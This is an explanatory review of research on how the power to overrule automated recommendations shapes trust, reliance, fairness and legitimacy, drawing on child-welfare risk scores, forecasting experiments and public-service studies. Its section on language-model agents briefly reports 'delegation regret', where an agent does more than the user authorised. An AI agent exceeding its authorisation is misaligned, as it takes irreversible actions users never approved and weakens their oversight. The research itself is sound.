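# How the power to overrule automated recommendations affects trust and perceived ethics

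## What does it mean to be able to overrule an automated recommendation?

Many automated systems recommend a decision that a person is free to reject. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced one at its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. When someone phones to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. The worker has the caller's account and hundreds of items of data about the children and adults involved. The tool condensed those data into a score from 1 to 20, reflecting the chance that the county would later remove a child from the home or receive another report about the child. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), workers could decide as they saw fit for most scores. When the predicted risk of removal reached 18 or more, the screen showed the label "mandatory screen-in",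 but a worker could still close the case without an investigation if a supervisor approved.

An automated recommendation is a decision, forecast or action that a statistical model or AI system proposes to a person. Override capability is a person's power to reject, replace or modify that recommendation before it takes effect. The reviewer is the person who holds this power, such as a caseworker, doctor, judge or analyst. The decision-subject is the person the decision is about, such as an applicant, patient or defendant. People often call this arrangement a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each output, or can change it, before it takes effect.

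Overruling is easier to define than to identify. A hotline worker who closes a case with the mandatory label has plainly overruled something. It is much harder to say what a worker overrules by investigating a call with a score of 9, since a 9 is a prediction of middling risk with no particular decision attached. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the county never expected staff to follow the score every time. It was one factor among several, along with the allegation itself, recent investigations and the resources available. Any count of "overrides" in such a setting therefore depends on what the researcher treats as an override.

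The power to overrule a system's recommendations might make the system more acceptable to its users and the people affected by its decisions, and it might also improve those decisions. Neither benefit guarantees the other, because the power can reassure people even when reviewers use it badly, and reviewers can catch mistakes that the public never hears about.

### Forms of override

The most limited form is bounded adjustment, which can restrict either the size or the number of changes a person makes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) used it to test whether a little control makes people more willing to use a model. Participants forecast how 20 high-school seniors had ranked on a standardised mathematics test, and could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some participants could adjust each of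 its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, while others could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

Another group in the same experiment had free adjustment, meaning they saw the model's forecast for each student and could enter any forecast they wanted. The comparison group could not correct the model's forecasts case by case, but the model was not imposed on them, because they chose at the outset whether to use it at all.

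A veto lets a person stop a recommendation, though not always replace it. A lot depends on what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, contrast a "gate" with a "switch". At a gate, the decision waits until someone approves it, so an absent or distracted reviewer holds everything up. With a switch, the system goes ahead unless someone steps in, so the same inattention lets every recommendation through. Baum and Laux reserve "human in the loop" for the gate, which is narrower than ordinary usage, and they think the difference between gate and switch matters for legal duties of human oversight.

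A reviewer who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging any of them, is in the loop but provides only nominal oversight. The recommendation in effect determines the outcome. Substantive oversight requires a reviewer who can and does detect bad recommendations and change the outcome.

The decision-subject, not the reviewer, starts an appeal, often after the decision has taken effect. A review that happens this late falls outside override capability as defined above, unless the authority suspends its decision while the appeal is pending. Contestability is the usual name for the decision-subject's ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. A successful appeal changes the result for the person who complained, while a periodic audit of past decisions may improve how the system treats later applicants. But an appeal requires someone to complain, which takes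 time and some idea of what went wrong.

### Who holds the power, and whose opinion is at issue

A driver who can overrule a navigation app also bears the consequences of doing so. At the hotline, the call worker holds the power to overrule (shared with a supervisor at the highest scores), but the family lives with the outcome. In studies of override, the power may belong to a user acting on their own behalf, a professional reviewer, or the person subject to the decision, who exercises it through an appeal.

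Studies also differ in whose opinion they collect. Researchers may ask the user, a manager who is deciding whether to buy the system, the decision-subject, or members of the public who will never encounter it. A finding about one group is weak evidence about another. Call workers may like a tool because they can overrule it, while the families they investigate have different concerns. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a qualitative study of affected communities in which general distrust of the child-welfare system and how staff and families learn about risk scores both affected people's sense of justice. Letting workers ignore the score would not obviously resolve either concern.

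In laboratory experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked some participants to bet on either a model's forecasts or their own, and others to bet on either the model's forecasts or a stranger's. Participants were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. This suggests that people are more reluctant to use an algorithm when it would replace them, though some caution is needed because the comparison is between two separate experiments.

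### Trust, reliance, fairness and legitimacy

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will serve one well. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Dietvorst and colleagues, for instance, asked participants to rate their confidence in the model's estimates from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

Perceived fairness is how fair people say a decision or procedure is. Perceived legitimacy is whether people accept that whoever made the decision had the right to make it. A rejected applicant might think the procedure was fair but the result was wrong. Another might not object to the result but still deny that a software company should have any say in it. Researchers also measure these attitudes with questionnaires, but the answers don't show how fair the decision actually was. Determining that requires examining the decisions themselves, for example by comparing error rates between groups.

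Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which a person's choices follow the system's recommendations. Much of the literature also calls this "trust". In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) observe that researchers commonly measure trust as either a stated attitude or agreement with recommendations. Their own study used agreement because it is closer to what people actually do. That is a sensible reason to measure reliance, but not to call it trust, because the two can differ. In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had watched both the model and themselves make forecasts reported almost identical confidence in each (2.63 for the model and 2.66 for themselves in the first study), yet most still chose to bet on their own forecasts.

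In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers seldom changed a decision to match the risk score, but the researchers found no principled resistance to the tool. The caseworkers thought the algorithm gave too much weight to historical data and lacked information about the context.

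The simplest measure of reliance is the share of people who choose the algorithm when they have to pick between it and their own judgment. In the first of the 2015 experiments, participants played a business-school admissions officer and decided whether their own estimates or the model's would determine their pay for all ten rounds. This gives a clear number, but the choice is all or nothing, and people who pick their own forecasts may think poorly of algorithms or may just be confident in their own ability.

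Weight of advice is a finer measure. A participant makes a first estimate, sees some advice, and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first guess towards the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports an experiment that used this measure, in which 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. A participant who first guessed 143 pounds and then changed to 152, for example, would have a weight of advice of (152 − 143) / (163 − 143) = 0.45. That was the average among participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm. The average was 0.30 among those who believed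 it came from other people, which would move the same first guess to only 149 pounds. Because the advice was identical, the difference must be due to how it was labelled.

If advice comes from one randomly chosen person, the best general policy is to average it with your own estimate, which gives it a weight of 0.5. People typically give it less. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. In the photograph experiment, the advice was really the average of 415 people's guesses, so even the participants who thought it came from an algorithm probably gave it too little weight.

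The measure has limits. An average weight of 0.45 could mean that everybody moved a little less than halfway toward the advice, or that 45% of people copied it and the rest ignored it. The formula also needs a first estimate, so it can't be used for a caseworker who sees the score before forming a view. A high weight doesn't necessarily show good judgment either, because following the advice is a mistake when the advice is wrong.

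### Types of experiment

In a vignette experiment, participants read about an invented situation and report what they think or would do. Researchers change one detail, such as whether a doctor can overrule the computer, to see whether it affects the answers. Vignettes are inexpensive, allow close control over what participants know, and can cover cases that would be unethical to stage. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka used scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant that gave automated and other information equal prominence, to find out whether people follow bad automated advice because they never look at the other evidence or because they see it and discount it. A vignette cannot establish how people behave when the loan, diagnosis or investigation is real.

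A conjoint experiment varies many details at once. Participants might repeatedly choose the better of two imaginary benefit systems that differ at random in accuracy, speed, whether an official can overrule the result and whether claimants can appeal. Over many choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature affects people's preferences and what they would give up for it. These estimates depend partly on the range of options shown. Human override will look more important when accuracy ranges from 80% to 85% than when it ranges from 50% to 95%. Participants also have to imagine how well the official would use the power to overrule.

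In incentivised experiments, participants' choices affect how much they earn. In the 2016 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants earned $5 if their forecasts were within 5 percentiles of the truth on average, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles of error. Participants could therefore earn less by preferring their own judgment, and because the researchers knew the students' true scores, they could check whether participants' changes helped. This is the only one of the three designs that bears directly on the quality of decisions. Still, the sums are small, no student is harmed by a bad forecast, and most participants are not professionals. This last limitation matters because Logg and colleagues found that experienced forecasters in national security relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

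Field studies fill part of this gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that workers may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of abuse, and that deliberately giving staff false scores would be unethical. They instead studied false scores that a technical fault had produced in Allegheny County. Other researchers have randomised access to correct scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, followed 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score next to the usual case records and kept their discretion. In another field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), the screen highlighted the highest score among the children in a report and included a reminder of how often children at each score entered foster care within two years. These trials can track outcomes for real children. But they compare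 decisions made with and without a score, and staff were free to decide for themselves in both cases, so the trials cannot isolate the effect of being able to overrule a score.

### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know makes mistakes, even when it does better than people. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in which statistical methods beat human judges, and clinical psychologists reacted with disbelief. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, who tried to explain the reluctance. In their five studies, the model always forecast better than the participants did. Of the people who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better, yet they were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered confidence in it,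 while seeing a human make larger mistakes mostly did not lower confidence in the human. Participants who had not seen the model's errors tended to choose it, so the finding is about what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues rightly object that later writers cite the paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general.

Automation bias is the opposite failing, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. The idea grew out of research on cockpits in the 1990s, much of it by Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who distinguished two types of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system failed to flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task, some of them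 with an automated aid. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges never were. The aid failed to report six events, and students using it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, it gave instructions that the gauges contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though they estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, below the true figure of 94%. Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review from 2010, both experts and novices show the bias, and neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

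De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnosis, where the person could in principle check a fact, such as the reading on a gauge. Research on algorithm aversion has instead mostly concerned forecasts of what people will do. Every forecaster is sometimes wrong, and each visible error gives the reviewer another reason to stop relying on the forecasts.

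## Are people more willing to use a recommendation they can overrule?

If people avoid a model because it makes mistakes, letting them correct a few might make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in their 2016 paper and found that far more people chose a model they could adjust than one they couldn't. Later experiments mostly agree. It is harder to tell whether people also trust the model more, because they can choose it more often without thinking any better of it.

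### The original experiments

The first experiment used the test-score task with 288 people in a university laboratory. Of those who faced an all-or-nothing choice between the model's forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model. When people could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% chose it, and when they could move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. The group with free adjustment has no comparable figure because its members did not have to choose between the model and themselves.

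People with this complete freedom still stayed fairly close to the model. Their forecasts differed from its by 8.18 percentiles on average, compared with 18.66 in the all-or-nothing group, where everyone wrote down forecasts without seeing the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues suspect that people who see the model's forecast before forming an opinion anchor on it. All three groups with some control over the model's forecasts were more accurate and earned more money than the all-or-nothing group, because fewer of their members relied on their own judgment alone.

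The next experiment tested how much control people need. The researchers told some of the 816 online participants that they could not change the model's forecasts, and told the rest that they could change each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. Only 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could change them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. The differences between those last three figures could easily be due to chance.

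This result is strange because a 2-percentile correction is close to useless when the model is typically off by 17.5. People who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 5.00 on average, yet those limited to 2 didn't use their full allowance either, moving the forecasts by only 1.33. The experiment doesn't show that any amount of control is enough, because nobody had an allowance below 2 percentiles or above 10.

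In both of these experiments people chose before they had used the model, but algorithm aversion usually appears after people have used one. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues gave 818 people no choice at first. Half had to submit the model's forecasts for 10 students unchanged, a quarter could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could use the forecasts freely. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process than people who could not, and limited adjustment was about as satisfying as free adjustment. People who could adjust were also slightly more confident that the process had performed well, but that difference was not statistically significant.

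Participants then learned how far off their forecasts had been and picked a method for 10 more. Over 80% of each group chose to use the model in some way, usually together with their own judgment. About half of those who had been adjusting the forecasts, with or without a limit, chose the same method again. More surprisingly, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use them unchanged.

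The limit on adjustments also helped accuracy. In the second round, people who used limited adjustment missed by 17.90 percentiles on average, about the same as people who used the model alone (18.20). People who adjusted freely missed by 20.25, and people who relied on themselves missed by 24.50. Participants picked their own methods, so these groups may have differed in other ways. But participants were randomly assigned to have either limited or free adjustment as an option, and those with the limited option did better as a group.

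### Replications

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the first experiment with a different task. Its 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. They could earn up to £5 for accurate predictions. Average demand was 190 bicycles and the model's average error was about 80, which participants knew. Some could only accept the model's predictions unchanged or reject them, some could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles, and some could use them freely. About half of the participants also saw charts of how each factor affected the model's predictions.

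The share choosing the model rose from 51.1% when people could not adjust it to 73.9% when they could. This power to adjust was modest, but it had a large effect even without an explanation. The charts made little difference. Of the people who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This doesn't prove that transparency is useless, because participants saw the charts before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had studied them. A better explanation might have had more effect. Bohlen and colleagues also calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed.

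Average errors were 128.3 bicycles for people who could not adjust the model, 109.5 for those who could adjust it by up to 50, and 100.0 for those who could use it freely. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. All three groups did worse than the model would have done alone.

By a rough calculation, the improvement in average error from 128.3 to 109.5 came from more people choosing the model, and their adjustments contributed little on balance. Suppose that people who chose the fixed model had its average error of 80. Then those who relied on themselves must have averaged about 179 for the whole group to reach 128.3. If adjustability had only raised the share choosing the model to 73.9%, and nobody had adjusted anything, the average error would have been about 106, close to the actual 109.5. This assumes that the people who refused the model were equally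 poor forecasters in both groups, which may not be quite right.

Free use did best here, even though free adjustment did worse than limited adjustment in the original research. One reason is that a quarter of the people in the limited-adjustment group chose not to use the model and never saw its predictions, whereas everyone with free use saw them. Some people also used the predictions well, and 67 of the 68 participants who beat the model had access to them.

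Sele and Chugunova also found higher uptake in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024). But Cheng and Chouldechova, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (2023), reran the original experiment with participants from two online recruitment platforms, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and only partly confirmed its results. They warn that such experiments are hard to reproduce with online participants. The second and third of the original experiments also used online participants.

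### Does choosing the model mean trusting it?

The design of these experiments makes it hard to establish that control builds trust. When the model is fixed, people choose between using it alone and using only their own judgment. When it is adjustable, they choose between using only their own judgment and combining it with the model. The combination should attract more people even if nobody's opinion of the model changes.

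Suppose a participant cares only about accuracy and expects an average error of 18 percentiles from their own forecasts, 20 from the model's, and 15 from the model's after a few corrections. This person will refuse the fixed model and accept the adjustable one. Anyone who would accept the fixed model should also accept the adjustable one, since they can always leave its forecasts alone. The whole increase from 32% to 76% could therefore consist of people who expect their own forecasts to be more accurate than the model's, but less accurate than the model's with their corrections, and none of them need trust the model more than before.

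Participants' confidence in the model fits this reading. In the first two experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people how confident they were in the model's forecasts and found no interesting differences between the groups. This result appears only in a footnote, but it is important for understanding trust because, in the first experiment, use of the model more than doubled while reported confidence in it stayed much the same.

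The third experiment offers better evidence that control changes attitudes. Compared with people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, those who could adjust them had more confidence in the model, and rated its performance higher, relative to themselves. But people in the model-only group made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never found out how bad they were at it. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made that group favour their own judgment. The difference may therefore partly reflect lower self-confidence among those who could adjust the forecasts, rather than more respect for the model.

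The effect may have little to do with algorithms. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, some could use an algorithm's forecasts and others an ordinary past participant's. The researchers described both sources as having the same average error. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm by 23 percentage points (from 46% to 69%) and the share choosing the human by 20 (from 21% to 41%). People seem to dislike committing in advance to fixed advice from any source, which the phrase "overcoming algorithm aversion" somewhat obscures.

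Nguyen (2023), in *Trust and Algorithmic Decision Making*, measured trust directly with a standard questionnaire. The 120 participants imagined using systems that drive vehicles, fly planes, check spelling or recommend films, with no control, some control or a lot of control. They trusted the systems less when they had no control, but trust did not differ significantly between some control and a lot. The study is small, appeared in an undergraduate journal and used only imagined situations, but it gives some reason to think that control can raise trust. The uptake experiments would be much stronger evidence if choosing a model were the same as trusting it.

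### Why a little control might be enough

Dietvorst and colleagues started from the idea that people want to correct errors. People who can't stand a model making a mistake they could have caught should be more willing to use it if they can step in. This probably explains part of the effect, but it doesn't easily explain why an allowance of only 2 percentiles worked so well. Even perfect corrections of that size could reduce the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5, yet the allowance raised the share choosing the model by 21 percentage points. If people cared only about accuracy, about a fifth of them must have thought the model's average error was larger than their own, but by less than 2 percentiles. More likely, many participants either overestimated what small corrections could do or wanted something besides accuracy.

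A feeling of control might explain this. On this view, people object to having no say, and a small say removes most of the objection. Nguyen asked participants to rate how much control they felt they had, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 2.13 with no control, 3.87 with some and 4.16 with a lot. Most of the increase came from having any control at all, and people's willingness to use the test-score model followed roughly the same pattern. Dietvorst and colleagues did not ask their participants how much control they felt, so in their experiments the explanation comes close to restating the result.

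People may also accept a forecast more readily because helping to make it gives them a sense of ownership, whether or not their contribution improved it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) cites research in which taking part in a forecast increased people's sense of ownership and their acceptance of it. People who took no part in making a forecast may also accept it more readily if someone has adjusted it. In an experiment cited in the same paper, people preferred forecasts that a person had adjusted to purely statistical ones, especially when the adjusted forecasts came with a human explanation. In a company, an adjustment can also show colleagues that someone has looked at the numbers.

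Researchers can separate these explanations by giving people control over how the model works, which Cheng and Chouldechova call "process control", rather than over what happens to its predictions, which they call "outcome control". In their experiments, people with process control could choose either which algorithm to train or which information it would use. Choosing the algorithm reduced aversion to it, but changing the inputs did not. Giving people both kinds of control reduced aversion no more than giving them one.

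None of the explanations easily fits these results. People who pick the training algorithm cannot correct a particular forecast later, so the hope of fixing individual errors cannot fully explain the results, although people might expect to have picked a better algorithm. If ownership were enough, changing the inputs should also have helped, since it seems at least as personal a contribution. Felt control can explain both findings only if people feel more in control when choosing an algorithm than when choosing inputs. That may be true, but somebody would have to measure it. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier summary of the same research, concludes only that involving users does not always make them rely more on the model.

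Extra control can also be a burden. Feddersen gave online participants real Walmart sales data and one of three versions of a forecasting program. One version hid how the forecast worked, another showed its components, such as the trend and the weekly cycle, and a third let people adjust those components individually. Seeing the components reduced harmful adjustments, but being able to adjust them led to the most harmful adjustments overall. Participants were most satisfied with the version that hid the components, and their comments suggested that the detail could overwhelm people without training. A designer who wants people to use a forecast therefore has little reason to offer every possible control.

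### When people care less about control

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, found a case where control did not seem to matter. They asked people to choose between an algorithm and a human expert to handle an investment. Each adviser would either give the participant "final say", including the right to refuse the transaction, or decide automatically. Each also offered an expected profit of either 3% or 21%. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

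When 211 participants made choices with hypothetical money, they slightly preferred algorithms that left the final decision to them. The average preference was 3.99 for those algorithms and 3.49 for algorithms that did not. The profit an algorithm offered mattered far more, explaining about 25% of the variation in answers, while control over the final decision explained just over 1%.

Schaap and colleagues then ran the experiment with another 210 people, giving each £1 to invest. Participants whose chosen adviser gave them final say saw one button to buy and another to abort. This time control had no statistically significant effect on which adviser they preferred, while expected profit still had a large effect. Schaap and colleagues go too far in concluding that control is unimportant when people choose an adviser with real stakes. The stake was £1 of the researchers' money, the difference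 between expected profits of 3% and 21% is very large, and they had chosen the sample size to detect medium effects, so they could easily have missed a small one.

The null result is still useful because the design avoids one problem with the test-score experiments. Participants compared two advisers, either of which might offer control, so the alternative to the algorithm was never their own unaided judgment. Control mattered less in this setting. Perhaps the power to overrule is most attractive to people who would otherwise do the task themselves and think they would do it well. Participants here thought they were making one-minute stock trades, and few people are likely to think they would do that well.

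The result for dating was the opposite. Schaap and colleagues asked 210 people to imagine that an algorithm or a human expert would choose a date for them, with a matching accuracy of either 75% or 95%. The average preference for the algorithm was 4.36 when it gave them the final say and 2.66 when it did not. Control explained more of the variation in preference than accuracy did. When only the algorithm offered the final say, people clearly preferred it, with an average of 5.55. When both advisers offered it, or neither did, people leaned towards the human. Most people think, probably correctly, that they know something about whom they would like to date that no adviser knows, which may explain why control mattered more here.

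### How much say managers want

Unlike people forecasting scores for a small bonus, managers may later have to defend a recommendation they accept. In *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making*, Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues (2021) asked managers how they would divide decisions between people and machines. Managers did not want to exclude machines, but they generally wanted people to have the larger say. Acceptance rose until the human share of the decision reached about 70%, and then levelled off. Managers disagreed a lot, however, with some preferring to give the machine the larger say and others wanting humans to have complete control.

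A 70% share is much more than the 2-percentile adjustment that satisfied people in the test-score experiment, but the two findings aren't measures of the same thing. A manager can ask for 70% of an imaginary decision without risking any money, whereas the forecasters would lose money if they insisted on too much influence. What a 70% share would mean in practice is also unclear. A manager might consider an unrestricted veto nearly complete control, yet use it so rarely that the machine makes almost every decision.

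Cade Massey, one of the researchers behind the test-score experiments, described something similar in *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. He had worked with schools that used a model to rank applicants. Staff were sceptical at first, but over time they came to follow the model almost completely, although they could change as much as they wanted. This is an anecdote from someone who wanted organisations to use such models, and the staff may have stopped checking rather than learned that the model was good. But it shows how people could adopt a system because they can overrule it, then later stop using that power.

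In the same interview, Massey's co-author Joseph Simmons advised companies not to tell staff that they must always follow a model. He also predicted that people would be more willing to ride in a self-driving car if they could take control in some unusual way, even if nobody ever needed to. Both researchers described their work as unfinished. Massey said they wanted to test the effect on professionals with real money at stake, which would be more informative than another experiment with student test scores.

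### Language-model agents

An AI agent built on a language model can carry out a series of actions, so a person may be able to change its plan, approve each step or stop it partway through. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested such agents with 248 people on simulated everyday tasks, varying how much users took part in planning and in carrying out the plan. The agents worked well when they had a good plan and users stepped in where necessary during execution. But users easily misjudged how far to trust an agent whose plan looked plausible, so reviewing a plan offers little protection if bad plans look much like good ones.

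*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) examined students' trust in a general-purpose agent that handled tasks such as a tuition deadline and an email to a professor. Whether an action could be undone mattered more to students than how much was at stake. The participants were technically skilled and the documents were synthetic, so less experienced people using their own files might be more cautious. The paper also discusses "delegation regret", which arises when an agent does more than the user authorised.

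Both papers study how people work with an agent, not whether they would choose an adjustable agent over a fixed one, so they do not directly test the uptake effect. They do suggest that the timing of control matters more for agents than it did for forecasts. Participants with the test-score model could change any forecast before submitting it, but a user cannot stop an email that an agent has already sent. *Assistant or Actor?* therefore proposes an interface that logs the reversible steps the agent has completed and highlights the planned step that would be irreversible, while the user can still stop it.

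## Do the people affected find a decision fairer when a human can overrule the machine?

In most experiments, people rate a decision as fairer or more acceptable when a human has a real part in it, though the effect is usually modest and accuracy often matters more. Some likely reasons why users prefer adjustable models, such as faith in their own corrections and a feeling of control, don't apply to the people affected, because they can't overrule the machine themselves. A visa applicant, for example, can at best rely on an official to do it. The people affected might still want a reviewer to have that power, because they expect the reviewer to catch mistakes, notice unusual circumstances or treat them with respect.

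### Visas and parking permits

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment in which 2,143 people in the UK chose between pairs of systems for processing permit applications. Everyone compared systems that the Home Office might use to decide on work visas. Some then compared systems for parking permits based on where the applicant lives, which leaves officials little discretion, while the rest compared systems for permits based on need and caring responsibilities, which leaves officials a lot. The systems varied at random in accuracy, cost and several other features, including how much of the decision the algorithm made (100%, 75%, 50% or 25%).

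People slightly preferred systems with human involvement. For visas, they were 4 percentage points more likely to choose a system if humans made 75% of the decision than if they made none of it. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 90% added 8 points, so the 75% human share had about the same effect as five percentage points of accuracy. Raising accuracy from 80% to 99% added 18 points, and raising the cost of each application from £10 to £1,000 subtracted 20. Results were similar for location-based parking permits, where the same human share added 3 points and 99% accuracy added 15.

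For the need-based permits, a 25% human share added 4 points, but shares of 50% and 75% added only 1. Horvath and colleagues conclude that people wanted to cap human input when officials had wide discretion. Perhaps people worried about favouritism, since an official who judges need has more room for it than one who checks an address, but the experiment did not test this. The 4-point gain was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. It is safer to conclude that a large human share didn't help here than that people objected to it.

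Participants also rated the fairness of each system on a seven-point scale, and human involvement affected these ratings even less. A 75% human share slightly raised perceived fairness for visas but had no reliable effect for either kind of parking permit.

Horvath and colleagues found little sign that people care less about an algorithm's accuracy when officials do most of the work. People preferred accurate algorithms about as strongly when humans made 75% of the decision as when they made none. The researchers had expected a difference, because accuracy should matter less if people value officials for correcting a computer's mistakes. Participants saw the features in a table, so they may have judged each as good or bad on its own, without working out how a human would change the effect of the others.

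The experiment is only indirect evidence about override because having a share in a decision is different from having the power to reject it. The same limit applies to the 70% share that managers wanted.

People who said they would rather apply for things through an official than through an app favoured human involvement in visa decisions, while those who preferred an app were indifferent to it. Knowledge of AI, which the researchers measured with a short quiz, made no clear difference.

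### Do people rate hybrid decisions like human ones?

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, found that people can rate a decision as fairer when a person and an algorithm both contribute to it than when either decides alone. Such a decision is often called a hybrid decision. People might also rate it like a human decision, because a person is still in charge, or place it between a human decision and a fully automated one.

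They asked 1,598 people in the United States to read about three public decisions: where to send police patrols, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Each of these required a prediction, such as the risk of violent crime in an area or a refugee's chance of finding work there. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four procedures, which stayed the same across all three decisions:

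- A human analysed the case and decided without an algorithm.
- A human had an algorithm's assessment, but always analysed the case as well before deciding.
- A human had the final say, but usually relied on the algorithm alone and only sometimes analysed the case.
- An algorithm decided, and no human could override it.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure and the accuracy of its predictions from 1 to 7, without learning the outcome of any case.

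| Procedure | Fairness: policing | Fairness: schools | Fairness: refugees | Fairness: overall | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Algorithm, human always analyses | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, human sometimes analyses | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The last two rows come close to isolating the effect of override. The algorithm usually decides in both, but in one a human could decide otherwise, and that procedure scored 0.20 points higher. Having the human analyse every case added another 0.36 points. So people gave some credit for the power to overrule and more for evidence that somebody would do the work needed to use it. The 0.20 may overstate the effect of the power alone, because the human in that procedure did analyse some cases. It is also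 a small effect, and for policing and refugees taken separately it could easily be due to chance.

Overall, people rated the procedure in which the human usually relied on the algorithm about as fair as a human deciding alone. To Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, this suggests that governments can delegate a good deal to machines without seeming less fair. They may be right, but the result should worry anyone who hopes that public opinion will keep human oversight substantive. Participants found the procedure reasonably fair even though they knew that the official often did no analysis of their own, which real applicants will seldom know.

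Participants expected an algorithm plus a diligent human to be the most accurate, which accounted for a considerable part of why they rated it as fairer than a human alone. Expected accuracy did not explain their dislike of full automation, because they thought the algorithm would be about as accurate as the human but still rated it as less fair. These findings are tentative because the researchers didn't randomise beliefs about accuracy, and people who already think a procedure is fair may call it accurate for that reason. Participants could also be wrong about which procedure is most accurate.

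The results of other studies are less clear. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a study by Nagtegaal in which public employees' ratings of hybrid decisions fell between their ratings of human and algorithmic ones, but were not statistically different from the human ratings. They also cite an experiment by Simmons in which 600 participants found a judge's bail decision equally fair with or without help from a computer program. In medicine, some experiments have found that patients accept a doctor who uses AI as readily as a doctor alone, while in others patients thought such a doctor less competent, empathetic or trustworthy.

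### Oversight and legitimacy

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, studied legitimacy instead of fairness. They had 294 people rate government decisions made by a computer program, and another 305 rate the same kinds of decisions made by a group of people. Each participant read 30 short descriptions and rated how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate, from −100 to +100. The descriptions gave an error rate between 10% and 50%. For the computer program, they also said whether the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision, had only notified citizens that a program was making it, or had done neither.

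Algorithmic decisions scored 8.94 on average with a professional overseeing them, −3.86 with notification alone and −26.39 with neither. After adjusting for the other details, decisions with an overseer scored 11 points higher than those with notification alone. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the error rate lowered the score by almost exactly the same amount, so people valued an overseer about as much as a fall in the error rate from 30% to 20%. Human involvement seemed less valuable in the visa experiment, where people valued a 75% human share only about as much as five points of accuracy, but both figures depend on the options the researchers chose to offer.

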